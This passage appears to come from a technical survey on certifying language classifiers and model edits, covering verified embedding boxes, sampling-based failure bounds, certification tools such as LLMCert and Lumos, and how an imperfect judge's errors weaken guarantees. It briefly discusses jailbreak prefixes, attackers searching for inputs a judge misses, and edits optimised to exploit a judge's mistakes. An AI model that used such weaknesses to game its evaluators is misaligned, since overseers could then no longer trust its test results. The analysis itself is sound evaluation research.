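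The 47.67% also includes rewordings in semantic boxes that no verifier had proved anything about. ERAN proved fewer than 2% of the boxes, so proofs probably covered a far smaller share of the rewordings. The test rewordings also came from the same sentences as the boxes and were made with the same methods, among others. The result therefore describes how well the boxes cover another typo or a changed tense, and it may not hold for a user who asks the question in an entirely different way.

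### What training and better verifiers add

With Marabou, the solver that Xie and colleagues built on, training on the boxes raised the share of boxes proved from 11.69% to 45.12% for the chatbot questions and from 61.57% to 82.24% for the medical ones. Adding the rewordings to the training data as ordinary examples left the chatbot share almost unchanged at 11.30% and cut the medical share to 38.22%. An ordinary example trains the classifier at one point, while the search in step 4 looks for errors throughout the box.

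Different verifiers can give very different results for the same classifier and boxes. Casadio and colleagues ran four of them on the best trained medical classifier:

| Verifier | Rotated boxes proved |
|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 88.41% |
| Marabou | 82.24% |
| ERAN | 57.36% |
| CORA | 29.10% |

ERAN and CORA compute an outer estimate of what the classifier can output. If the estimate is too loose, they can't prove that the classifier is right everywhere in a box, even when it is. An unproved box therefore doesn't necessarily contain a mistake, and verifiability depends on the tool as well as the classifier. CORA's verifiability rose to 55.73% when it used zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that can fit the data more closely.

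In 2024, Casadio and colleagues contributed a language benchmark to the annual competition for neural network verifiers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still lists results on it. Better verifiers can verify more of the boxes in such a benchmark, but they can't change which sentences those boxes contain.

Training on boxes also makes the classifier accept more questions it should reject. On the chatbot questions, recall (the share of relevant questions that the classifier accepts) rose from 91.29% to 98.63%, but precision (the share of accepted questions that are relevant) fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. With a much larger embedding model, precision fell from 96.74% to 60.18%, so about four in ten accepted questions were not about the chatbot's identity. A footnote swaps the formulas for precision and recall, but the paper's discussion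 uses both words in their normal sense. For an edit judge, the same training would probably reduce misses but increase false accepts, as lowering the threshold does.

### How a box can be both verified and wrong

The specification depends on two assumptions that do not appear in the proof. The embedding model must place sentences with similar meanings close together and other sentences far away, and the rewordings must keep the meaning of the original.

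Casadio and colleagues illustrate the danger with the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna reworded it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If this rewording helps to define the box, step 3 enlarges the box to include it, step 4 trains the classifier to accept it, and step 5 may prove that the classifier accepts every vector in the box. The proof would be correct, but it would guarantee that the system treats a question about enjoying conversation as a question about whether it is human.

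Whether a wrongly included question matters depends on what the box is for. If the box is meant to catch questions that need a controlled answer, a user occasionally gets an irrelevant disclosure. If it is meant to contain only safe questions, a dangerous one could come with a proof that it is safe. If it defines what a model edit covers, the system would apply the new fact to a question that the fact doesn't concern.

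#### How often rewordings change the meaning

Two people compared 290 rewordings with their originals and judged whether each still belonged to the same class. For Vicuna's rewordings in the chatbot dataset, one person found the label wrong in 20% of cases and the other in 24%, compared with 1% and 5% for the rule-based changes. For Vicuna's rewordings of the medical questions, they found wrong labels in 4% and 0% of cases, but one of them was unsure about another 26%. These rates are rough because Vicuna produced only 50 of the rewordings for each dataset and the two people often disagreed about which ones had changed class.

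Even a modest error rate can affect most boxes. If one rewording in five changes class and the errors are independent, all five rewordings of a sentence keep its class with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about two thirds of the boxes would contain at least one bad rewording. The errors probably cluster on sentences that are hard to rephrase, in which case fewer boxes would be affected.

Some bad rewordings are easy to spot, such as "Baldness is upon thee!" for "Hair loss!" Others are subtler. Vicuna turned a user's question about getting headaches when they don't eat enough into one about low blood sugar, which the user hadn't mentioned. A medical classifier should accept both questions, but an edit about low blood sugar might apply only to the second. Rewordings that are good enough to define a broad class may therefore be too loose to define what an edit covers.

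#### Filtering the rewordings

To remove bad rewordings, Casadio and colleagues kept only those whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.6. This removed 33% of Vicuna's rewordings of the chatbot questions with the smallest embedding model and 18% with the largest. The filter checks whether a rewording keeps the original meaning by assuming that sentences with close vectors have similar meanings, so it can't catch a rewording that changes the meaning but stays close to the original.

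The table shows how the filter affected the boxes, for classifiers that used the smallest embedding model and were trained on the boxes. The last row counts rewordings of sentences from the other class.

| | Chatbot, before | Chatbot, after | Medical, before | Medical, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes proved | 15.92% | 21.89% | 70.61% | 73.47% |
| Boxes with an embedding error | 1 of 3,400 | 3 of 3,400 | 0 of 989 | 0 of 989 |
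| Wrong-class rewordings inside | 72 of 40,270 | 101 of 40,270 | 0 of 12,709 | 0 of 12,709 |

Filtering made the boxes smaller and easier to verify, but the number with an embedding error rose from one to three. Casadio and colleagues conclude that these errors don't seem severe, since they affected at most 0.09% of the boxes. The sentences they found inside the boxes include "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?" Some labels were already doubtful. For example, the dataset lists "are robot you you a" as a question that needs no disclosure because it is ungrammatical, although it may closely resemble a word-level rewording of a real identity question.

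The 0.09% is probably too low. It appears to include errors only from boxes that the verifier had proved, but it is calculated over all 3,400 boxes, of which only about 744 were proved. Three errors in 744 boxes is 0.4%. The errors appear to be limited to proved boxes because classifiers with the same boxes have different numbers of wrong-class rewordings inside them. Counting only proved boxes would also explain why the count rose after filtering, since more boxes were proved.

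The other reason is that the test sentences come only from the other class. The question about enjoying conversation began as a rewording of an identity question, so if it fell inside a proved box, it would count towards generalisability instead of embedding error. Embedding error therefore can't detect the failure that Casadio and colleagues use to introduce the problem. About a fifth of Vicuna's chatbot rewordings are mislabelled, so this failure could be the more common kind of error.

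Generalisability is also less informative in this experiment than its name suggests. The medical test set has 15,530 rewordings, exactly as many as before filtering, and appears to consist of the same sentences that defined the boxes. Each box contains its own rewordings by construction, so it is unsurprising that 70.05% of the rewordings lay in proved boxes when 70.61% of the boxes were proved.

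### Do nearby vectors mean similar things?

Small changes that reverse a sentence's meaning are a good test of the first assumption. *Sentence Smith* (2025) makes controlled changes to sentences and tests whether embedding models can distinguish the results from true paraphrases. The models often failed on negations and antonyms, while replacing a word with a more general one caused only about 9% of the confusions. A box around "Boris Johnson is the UK PM" could therefore easily contain "Boris Johnson is not the UK PM". The best small model on a widely used embedding leaderboard came only 20th in this test, so a developer can't rely on general rankings to choose an embedding model for this task.

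A region fitted to known examples may also fit new ones badly. When Rizwan and colleagues trained their network to separate paraphrases from unrelated prompts, new paraphrases tended to lie further from the edit than the average training paraphrase, and new unrelated prompts tended to lie closer than the nearest unrelated prompt in training. They set each edit's radius to the distance of its furthest training paraphrase plus a small margin. A larger margin includes more new paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts. A box drawn around a handful of rewordings involves the same tradeoff on each side.

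A sentence's consequences are harder to capture with vectors than its paraphrases. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tests five ways of using simple vector geometry instead of an entailment classifier to decide which propositions a sentence contains, and none worked. One approximates a sentence's vector with a weighted sum of its propositions' vectors. The part left over was 0.94 with one embedding model and 0.9999 with another, where 1 means that the propositions account for none of the sentence's vector. Two others mostly measured sentence length.

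This was a pilot on only 48 sentences, and a trained network that combines the vectors in a more complex way might still work. But the pilot makes it unlikely that a plain box around an edit's vector would contain the edit's consequences and little else. If the judged region includes "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", the developer may have to embed that question and draw a separate box around it.

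### Boxes inside larger models

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied rotated boxes to much larger classifiers, which detect toxic prompts and are built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the boxes around the vectors in each model's last hidden layer and verified only the step that turns such a vector into a score. That step multiplies each coordinate x_i by a weight w_i, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1. If the box runs from l_i to u_i in each dimension, the lowest possible sum is

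z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.

The classifier accepts the whole box exactly when this sum gives a score above the threshold. The check needs no solver and takes almost no time, even for a model with eight billion parameters, because the proof uses very few of them.

Every box failed the check. Kezins and colleagues take this as proof of safety holes, but a box can fail at a corner where there are no prompts. Suppose four toxic prompts have the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the classifier computes z = x₁ + x₂ + 4 and accepts a prompt when z is positive. For these prompts z is 7, 1, 6 and 2, so the classifier accepts all four. The box around them also contains the corner (−3, −2), where z is −1, so the box fails. In thousands of dimensions, the worst corner combines thousands of extreme values that may never occur together in a real prompt.

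Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the vector at the failing point can't be turned back into text, so we can't check whether a real prompt lies there. By contrast, when Xie and colleagues found a counterexample for an image classifier, they could look at it.

The boxes also missed many of the prompts they should have contained. The box for Llama was built from 9,900 toxic prompts but contained only 23% of 100 other toxic prompts. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to how widely the model spreads its representations of harm. The number of dimensions may explain many of the misses. A new vector from the same source has about one chance in 5,000 of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones in a given dimension. Llama's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and if these were independent, about 44% of new vectors would fall within the range in every dimension.

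Splitting the Llama box into several smaller ones raised the share to only 28%. Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, which contained up to 97% of the new toxic prompts for Llama. With the mixture, the result is the probability that a vector drawn from the fitted distribution scores above the threshold, so it no longer covers the worst case.

#### Regions around tokens

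An edited language model receives a vector for each token rather than one for the whole sentence, so a proof about the whole model has to start from regions around the token vectors. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares the size of these regions with the distances between tokens in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Its proofs allow each coordinate to move by about 0.001. Among the model's 30,522 tokens, even the closest pair differs by 0.030 in some coordinate, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106.

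No token can turn into another inside such a region, so the proof covers one sentence and nearby vectors that no typed text can produce. The proof protects adequately against an attacker who can alter the vectors directly, which is the threat it was designed to address. For a model edit, the proof adds almost nothing to an ordinary test of that sentence. Tao and Thakur used even smaller boxes to repair BERT, though the distances between tokens may differ in that model.

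### Getting back to text

Two recent methods keep the region tied to actual sentences, but neither offers a proof that covers a continuous region. *Label Forensics* (2025) estimates how far a sentence's vector can move before a classifier's label changes. It adds random noise to the vector, uses a second model to decode the result into text, and gives that text to the classifier. If the label stays the same in more than, say, 70% of the trials, the method tries more noise; otherwise it tries less.

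A developer can read the decoded sentences, but not a plain box. However, the radius depends on the decoder, which may return fluent text for a vector that no sentence maps to. A 70% cut-off also allows up to 30% of the sentences to receive a different label. The result is estimated from samples and describes only the classifier's labels, which may be wrong.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) avoids decoding by starting from two finite lists of texts. One contains changes that should keep the meaning of a sentence x, such as synonyms, and the other contains changes that should alter it, such as negations. The method takes the largest squared distance from x to any text on the first list, R²_inv, and the smallest squared distance to any text on the second, R²_sig. It then computes

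Δ² = R²_sig − R²_inv.

If Δ² is positive, some ball around x contains every listed paraphrase and none of the listed changes in meaning. If it is negative, no such ball exists. For the edit about Pittsburgh's twin city, Δ² is negative whenever the Portsmouth prompt is closer to x than the paraphrase is.

This certificate is exact and easy to check, and every point it covers is a real text. But it covers only the texts on the lists, so a new rewording could fall inside or outside the ball. A person or a judge also has to decide which list each text belongs on.

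## What does sampling from the judged region establish?

Random sampling lets a developer test a limited number of sentences and still make a claim about sentences that nobody tested. For an edit e, with the judge J and the threshold t already fixed, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a generator, which can be any program or model that produces candidate inputs at random.
2. Run the judge on each candidate x and keep x if J(e, x) ≥ t.
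3. Give each accepted input to the edited model f′ and record whether the answer meets the requirement.
4. Use the number of failures to compute an upper bound on the failure rate.

Every test input is a real text, so the embedding gap doesn't arise. The developer doesn't need to look inside either model. If the judge accepts one candidate in twenty, 300 tests require about 6,000 candidates, and judging that many takes little compute even with a large judge.

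### The exact binomial bound

Suppose f′ fails on a share p of the accepted inputs that the generator produces. The number of failures in n independent tests then follows a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson published an exact way to bound p in 1934. After k failures, their upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. If the true rate were above the bound, a result this good would have a probability below δ. Setting δ to 0.05 gives 95% confidence, which means that the procedure produces a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

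Software usually computes the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form to bound how often a prompted judge misses an attack.

With no failures, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, and the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). For 300 tests and δ = 0.05, the bound is just under 1%.

| Failures | Tests | 95% upper bound |
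|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 7.0% |
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.57% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

The first row is a result from *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which certifies rules for when a model should decline to answer. One rule failed only once in 28 tests, but with so few tests the upper bound on its failure rate was 16%, above the 15% limit, so it didn't qualify. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many tests, so sampling can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% or 0.1%, but not below one in a billion.

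If the edited model picks its words at random, it may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Each test then draws both a question and a reply, and the bound accounts for variation in both. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a single prompt, so only the replies vary. When no sampled reply is harmful, the lower bound on the probability of harm is zero, but the upper bound is positive. This result is consistent with the model being perfectly safe but does not prove it.

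The candidates that the judge rejects can be tested too, because f′ should answer them as the original model did, and checking this doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the bounds on accepted and rejected candidates to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs δ = 0.025, which raises the bound for 300 tests without a failure from 0.99% to 1.22%.

### What the 1% refers to

The judged region R is only a set of inputs. It has no failure rate until something assigns probabilities to its members, and here the generator does that. The bound is on

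p = P(f′(x) fails, given that J(e, x) ≥ t), with x drawn from the generator.

*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) bounds a quantity of the same form, the probability that two models disagree on a decision given that a score reaches a threshold. Neither bound is a guarantee about every member of the region. If a generator were equally likely to produce each of a million different accepted questions, a 1% failure rate would mean that f′ fails on 10,000 of them.

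The bound also gives no information about inputs that the generator never produces. Suppose a developer tests the edit about Boris Johnson with a language model that rewords the question, always in standard English, and produces questions like "Who currently serves as prime minister of the UK?" Real users also type "whos running the uk rn", "Qui est le Premier ministre britannique ?" and "Whose name goes on letters from the head of the British government?" If the judge accepts all three, they belong to R, but tests generated by this model won't include them.

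Suppose such questions make up 20% of the accepted questions from real users, and the edited model fails on half of them. Users then see a failure rate of at least 10%, while the developer's 300 clean tests give a valid bound of 1%. With 30,000 clean tests, the bound would fall to 0.01%, but the users' failure rate would not change. Even if the generator matched users perfectly on the other 80%, the developer could only conclude from the 300 tests that the users' failure rate is at most 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or 20.8%.

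A bound on the failure rate for generated inputs can carry over to users' inputs if the generator can produce everything users ask. If no accepted input is more than M times as likely to come from a user as from the generator, the users' failure rate is at most M times the generator's. With M = 5, a 1% bound for the generator becomes a 5% bound for users. If users write slang that the generator never produces, no finite M exists, so this method gives no bound for users.

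The developer can add a step that translates questions or rewrites them in slang, and ideally compute a separate bound for each style. Logged user queries are another source of questions and reflect how people write, but the log may contain few questions about a new edit.

### Certificates over distributions of prompts

A group led by Isha Chaudhary and Gagandeep Singh has developed this kind of certification for language models, though not for edits. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) introduced LLMCert-C, which bounds how often a model correctly answers questions about supplied passages. They published a later version in 2026 as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*.

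LLMCert-C draws questions from a knowledge graph. For general knowledge, it starts at a fixed entity, follows a random path through the graph and asks what lies at the end. For example, one path leads from Chandler Bing to the actor who played him and then to the actor's date of birth. The graph determines which questions belong and which answers are right. Each prompt lists several answers, so a program can check the model's choice by matching strings. A certificate uses 250 independent prompts and gives lower and upper bounds with 95% confidence.

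The table shows average bounds on the probability of a correct answer. The noisy prompts contain shuffled passages and distracting text.

| Model | General knowledge, plain | General knowledge, noisy | Medicine, plain | Medicine, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.72–0.83 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 |

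These models are old, but the differences between columns show how much a certificate depends on its generator. The general-knowledge bounds for Gemini-1.5-Flash don't overlap, although both sets of questions come from the same graph. Both results can be correct because they describe different distributions. The paper's abstract refers to the probability that a model correctly answers "any prompt drawn from these distributions", but "any" here means a randomly drawn prompt rather than every prompt.

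The generator's wording is also narrow. It writes the general-knowledge questions in a notation such as "Chandler Bing→(actor)→(birth date)→?", which few users would type. Each type of medical question comes from five to seven templates. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh also converted all text to ASCII, which has no accented letters or non-Latin scripts. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a model can answer the same question in Arabic or in a casual message.

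*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses LLMCert-B to certify a different property, bias between demographic groups. Each trial takes a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, adds the same random prefix to each and compares the model's replies. The prompts belong in the set because of how the system builds them, while an automated detector decides whether the replies are biased. On one of the two datasets, the detector matched human judgement in 76% of cases.

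Each certificate uses 50 trials, so the best possible result, with all 50 unbiased, is a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1. Several models reached or nearly reached this limit, and the certificates can't show which of them is least biased.

The results for Mistral-7B show that a generator must produce a kind of input often enough for it to appear in the sample. With prefixes of 100 random tokens, the model's average bounds on the first dataset were 0.92–1.00. With variations on known jailbreaks (texts written to get around a model's safety training), they fell to 0.22–0.42. Random sampling could produce any jailbreak of exactly 100 tokens, but there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible prefixes, so 50 draws have practically no chance of including a jailbreak. Likewise, if a generator uses slang in one question per million, a sample of 300 will almost certainly leave slang untested.

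*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to more complex systems with a programming language in which a developer specifies how to draw prompts and which responses are acceptable. It certifies with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) reveals private email information at least 24% of the time under an adversarial distribution of prompts. This lower bound on the failure rate is evidence of a fault, but a developer who wants to show that an edit works needs an upper bound.

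Lumos can also express an earlier method for certifying whole conversations. That method connects harmful questions whose embeddings are similar and samples conversations as paths through the resulting graph. Of these methods, it comes closest to sampling from a judged region, because a model's similarity scores determine which conversations the certificate covers. But each question only has to resemble the one before it, so a conversation can drift off topic, as chained paraphrases do.

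LLMCert-C and LLMCert-B construct prompts that belong to the target set by design, so they need no judge to filter them. A developer could do the same for an edit by writing templates for it. With a judge, the developer can use a freer generator that covers more of R, but the judge's mistakes then affect which inputs get tested. Mistakes in grading the answers also matter. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a set of human-labelled examples to adjust statistical tests for an imperfect judge.

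### Why the draws must be independent

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of passing all n tests only if the outcome of one test doesn't affect the chances in another. Suppose a developer draws 30 questions and rewords each in ten ways, for a total of 300 tests. If the model always gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the sample contains only 30 independent results. With no failures, the correct upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5%, not 1%. A model that fails on 5% of questions would pass all 300 tests about 21% of the time, compared with about twice in ten million if the tests were independent.

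A developer can easily introduce dependence between samples by accident. If a language model is asked for a list of 300 different questions, each question depends on the ones before it. Calling the generator separately for each question, with the same instructions and fresh randomness, avoids this. The developer should also keep duplicates, because removing them changes the distribution and makes each draw depend on the earlier ones.

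When several outputs are connected, the solution is to count them as one test. LLMCert-B counts each set of prompts this way. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) studies AI agents that choose tools over several rounds, where a choice in one round can affect the next. It counts each complete sequence of rounds as a single success or failure under a safety specification declared in advance.

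### Why the test sample cannot also tune the edit

The bound assumes the developer fixed f′, J and t before drawing the test questions. Suppose the first version of an edit fails on 12 of 300 questions, and the developer adjusts it until all 300 pass. The formula would again give 1%, but the result would no longer support that number. An editor that memorised the 300 answers would get the same perfect score and could fail on every other question.

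Trying many versions and keeping the best causes a milder form of the same problem. An edited model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 independent tests. If a developer tries 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes all 300 is about 63%.

Dividing δ by the number of versions corrects for this, as long as the developer fixes the list of versions before seeing the test questions. With 20 versions, a perfect score on 300 questions gives a bound of 2.0%. Alternatively, the developer can tune on one sample and test on a fresh one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* sets its thresholds on one part of the data, freezes them, and computes its bounds on another.

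Adjusting the judge's threshold after seeing the results also counts as tuning. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* divides δ among its candidate thresholds, but for its reported certificate it takes those thresholds from the same data it uses to compute the bounds. The paper calls this version a higher-power estimate and claims the exact guarantee only for a variant with separate samples.

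### Compared with a proof over all inputs

A proof that f′ meets the requirement throughout R would cover the slang, the French question and any string an attacker might find. A 1% bound on the failure rate allows failures on all of these, and an attacker can search for them instead of drawing inputs at random. The bound is more helpful for ordinary use, where an occasional wrong answer may be acceptable and the developer mainly wants to know how often wrong answers occur.

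Sampling is feasible for models that no solver can handle. Each LLMCert-C certificate took 10 to 20 minutes, and the method also works on closed models such as GPT-4o because it needs only their answers. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude in *Lumos* that statistical certification offers "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". This claim is too strong for model editing, because SERAC's routing rule guarantees that outputs outside R stay unchanged.

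*BEAVER* (2025) explores the possible replies to a single prompt token by token and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the reply has a given property. It then samples prompts to draw a conclusion about a distribution of prompts. For an edit, this method could bound the probability of a wrong answer to each sampled question without relying on a handful of random replies. A generator would still write the questions, so the French question would remain untested if the generator wrote only in English.

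## How do the judge's errors pass into the guarantee?

A proof or a sample can bound how often the edited model fails on the judged region R, but users depend on how often it fails on the true scope S. One inequality connects the two. Take a distribution of inputs, such as the queries users send, and let P(R) and P(S) be the shares of queries that fall in R and in S. Let m be the judge's miss rate, the share of queries in S that it leaves out of R. If the edited model fails on at most a share ε of the queries in R, then

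failure rate on S ≤ m + ε · P(R)/P(S).

The proof splits S into the queries the judge rejects and those it accepts:

1. Rejected queries make up a share m of S. Even if the model fails on all of them, they add only m to the failure rate.
2. Accepted queries lie in R, and failures in R make up at most ε · P(R) of all queries. Even if every one of those failures is also in S, they make up at most ε · P(R)/P(S) of S.

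With a perfect proof over R, ε is 0 and only the miss rate m remains. If the judge misses 5% of the in-scope queries, the proof doesn't cover them. Under SERAC's routing rule, most of those queries will fail because they go to the base model, which still gives its old answer. An editor that alters the parameters may still get some of them right, but this isn't guaranteed.

The inequality assumes that the developer specified the required answer correctly. Suppose the formula requires "Boris" as the first token for every query in R, but a third of the in-scope queries are about consequences, such as where Johnson is prime minister. The model can then satisfy the formula on all of R and still answer up to a third of S wrongly. The inequality therefore needs a third term for accepted queries whose required answer is wrong.

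All the quantities must also refer to the same distribution. A developer can't take ε from a generator that writes only standard English, take m from real users and add the two.

### What a proof promises about a false accept

Misses leave part of S without a guarantee. False accepts are worse, because the guarantee covers them and requires the wrong behaviour. If the judge accepts "Who was the UK PM in 1990?", a proof that the model answers "Boris" throughout R also proves that it gets this question wrong. An edit that failed the requirement on this question might have served the user better. The same problem occurs when a verified box contains a sentence of the wrong class, as in Casadio and colleagues' example about enjoying conversation.

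Some false accepts do no harm. For example, the answer to "Who was Mayor of London in 2010?" is Boris Johnson with or without the edit. SERAC's counterfactual model receives the question as well as the edit, so it may still answer the 1990 question correctly. Harm is most certain when the system returns a stored answer or when the developer has proved that it always does.

If the system changes nothing outside R, the edit affects at most a share a of the queries outside S, where a is the judge's false-accept rate. This bound is useful only if a is small for the queries users send. In one of Singh's tests, INLAY applied edits where it shouldn't have 97% of the time. An extra check on whether the query concerned the stored relation, not just the same subject, reduced this only to 67%.

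### One in-scope query in a thousand

Suppose users send 1,000,000 queries, of which 1,000 are in scope. The judge misses 5% of those and falsely accepts 1% of the rest.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | 950 | 50 |
| Out of scope | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The edit reaches 950 queries that it should and 9,990 that it shouldn't, so under 9% of the queries in R belong there. On a balanced test with 1,000 queries of each kind, the same judge would accept 950 in-scope queries and 10 out-of-scope ones, so 99% of the accepted queries would belong. To reach even 90% on the full million queries, the judge could falsely accept only about one in 9,500 out-of-scope queries.

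The example may overstate some judges' errors. Most user queries are unrelated to the edit, and a judge that falsely accepts 1% of questions chosen to resemble the edit may accept almost no unrelated ones. But real systems store many edits. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of accepting an unrelated query for each of 100 edits, 63% of unrelated queries would trigger at least one edit.

The bound on S is also weaker because in-scope queries are rare. P(R)/P(S) is 10,940/1,000, or about 10.9. If 300 clean tests show that the model fails on at most 1% of R, the inequality gives a failure rate on S of at most 5% + 10.9%, or 15.9%. The 1% limit allows about 109 failures, and all of them could be among the 950 in-scope queries in R. Tests drawn from R do little to rule this out, because only about 26 of the 300 would be in scope.

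A developer can do better by having people pick out the accepted queries that belong and testing the model only on those. A 1% failure rate on these queries gives 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or just under 6%. But finding 300 of them requires labelling about 3,450 accepted queries.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the problem. The judge classifies 99.0% of the million queries correctly, but a judge that rejected every query would classify 99.9% correctly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with an agreement rate of r can misestimate a proportion by up to 1 − r in either direction. The judge here comes close to that limit. It misclassifies 1.004% of the queries and overestimates the share that are in scope by 0.994 percentage points, giving 1.094% when the true share is 0.1%.

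### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold t reduces false accepts but increases misses. The error rates in this table are invented, and the last column assumes ε = 1%.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-accept rate | Right queries reached | Wrong queries reached | Share of R in scope | Bound on failures in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 15.9% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 0.1% | 850 | 999 | 46% | 16.8% |
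| 0.99 | 40% | 0.01% | 600 | 100 | 86% | 40.7% |

Raising the judge's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes nine tenths of the false accepts but hardly changes the bound on S, because the smaller region offsets most of the effect of the extra misses. With a perfect proof, the same change would triple the bound, from 5% to 15%. A strict judge therefore weakens the guarantee more for a developer with a strong proof than for one with a rough statistical bound.

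The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a miss and a false accept are equally bad, 0.99 is best, with 500 mistakes compared with 1,149 and 10,040. A threshold of 0.5 is best only if a miss is at least 90 times as bad as a false accept. That seems unlikely for a fact about the prime minister, but it is plausible for an edit that makes a model refuse to help with a dangerous task, because after a miss the model gives out the instructions, while a false accept is only an unnecessary refusal.

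### Why an average cannot cover every input

The claim "the edited model is right on every input in S" applies to each input separately. A 5% miss rate means some inputs in S have no guarantee, and the rate doesn't show which ones.

An average also weights each mistake by how often the input occurs. Suppose 8% of in-scope queries are in slang, and the judge misses half of those and 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is about 5%, but the rate is 50% for a user who always writes in slang. An attacker who finds one query that the judge misses can send it every time and get a miss rate of 100%.

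Even the average is hard to measure on real queries. In the base-rate example, the judge rejects 989,060 queries, and only 50 of them are misses. If people label 1,000 rejected queries at random, they will probably find no misses. If they find none, the 95% upper bound on the share of misses among rejected queries is 0.3%. But 0.3% of the rejected queries is almost 3,000, compared with the 950 in-scope queries that the judge accepted, so the sample is consistent with a miss rate as high as 76%. Developers can get a tighter bound on the miss rate by writing in-scope questions themselves, but it applies only to questions like the ones they wrote.

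### Optimising an edit against its judge

A judge's error rates are measured on ordinary inputs, before anyone has tried to get a good score from the judge. Optimising for that score changes which inputs and answers the judge sees.

An editor trained on queries sampled from R also learns from the judge's mistakes. In the base-rate example, more than nine in ten of the training queries would be out of scope, and the editor would learn to answer "Boris Johnson" to all of them.

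Random errors in a judge's grading also inflate the highest score among candidate edits, and the inflation grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a developer makes 100 candidate edits that each answer 80% of the test questions correctly, and the judge's score for each edit is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 92 or 93 on average, although that edit is no better than the others. With 10,000 candidates, the highest score will be about 99 on average.

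Gradient training is a much more powerful search than picking the best of 100, and it can exploit a judge's systematic mistakes as well as its random ones. If a judge tends to pass confident answers, an edit that makes the model sound confident will score well whether or not the answers are right. Dorner and colleagues cite several earlier findings that judges favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality.

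The judge's error rate measured before the optimisation therefore can't support a guarantee about the finished edit. The developer needs people to label a fresh sample of the finished model's answers.

### Correcting for known error rates

Statistical corrections combine a judge's verdicts with a smaller set of human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, is the simplest. Suppose a judge grades the edited model's answers. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers is right, the judge passes a share

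p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.90 and a pass rate of 0.90, θ is 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94. The raw pass rate is too low because nearly all the answers are right and the judge wrongly fails one in twenty of those. If fewer than two thirds of the answers were right, the same judge's pass rate would be too high.

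In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that allows for uncertainty in p, q₀ and q₁. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

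The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the test answers as on the labelled ones, but the share of right answers can differ between the two sets. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the usual large-sample theory also requires the two sets to be independent and q₀ + q₁ − 1 to differ from zero. If it equals zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts give no information about which answers are right.

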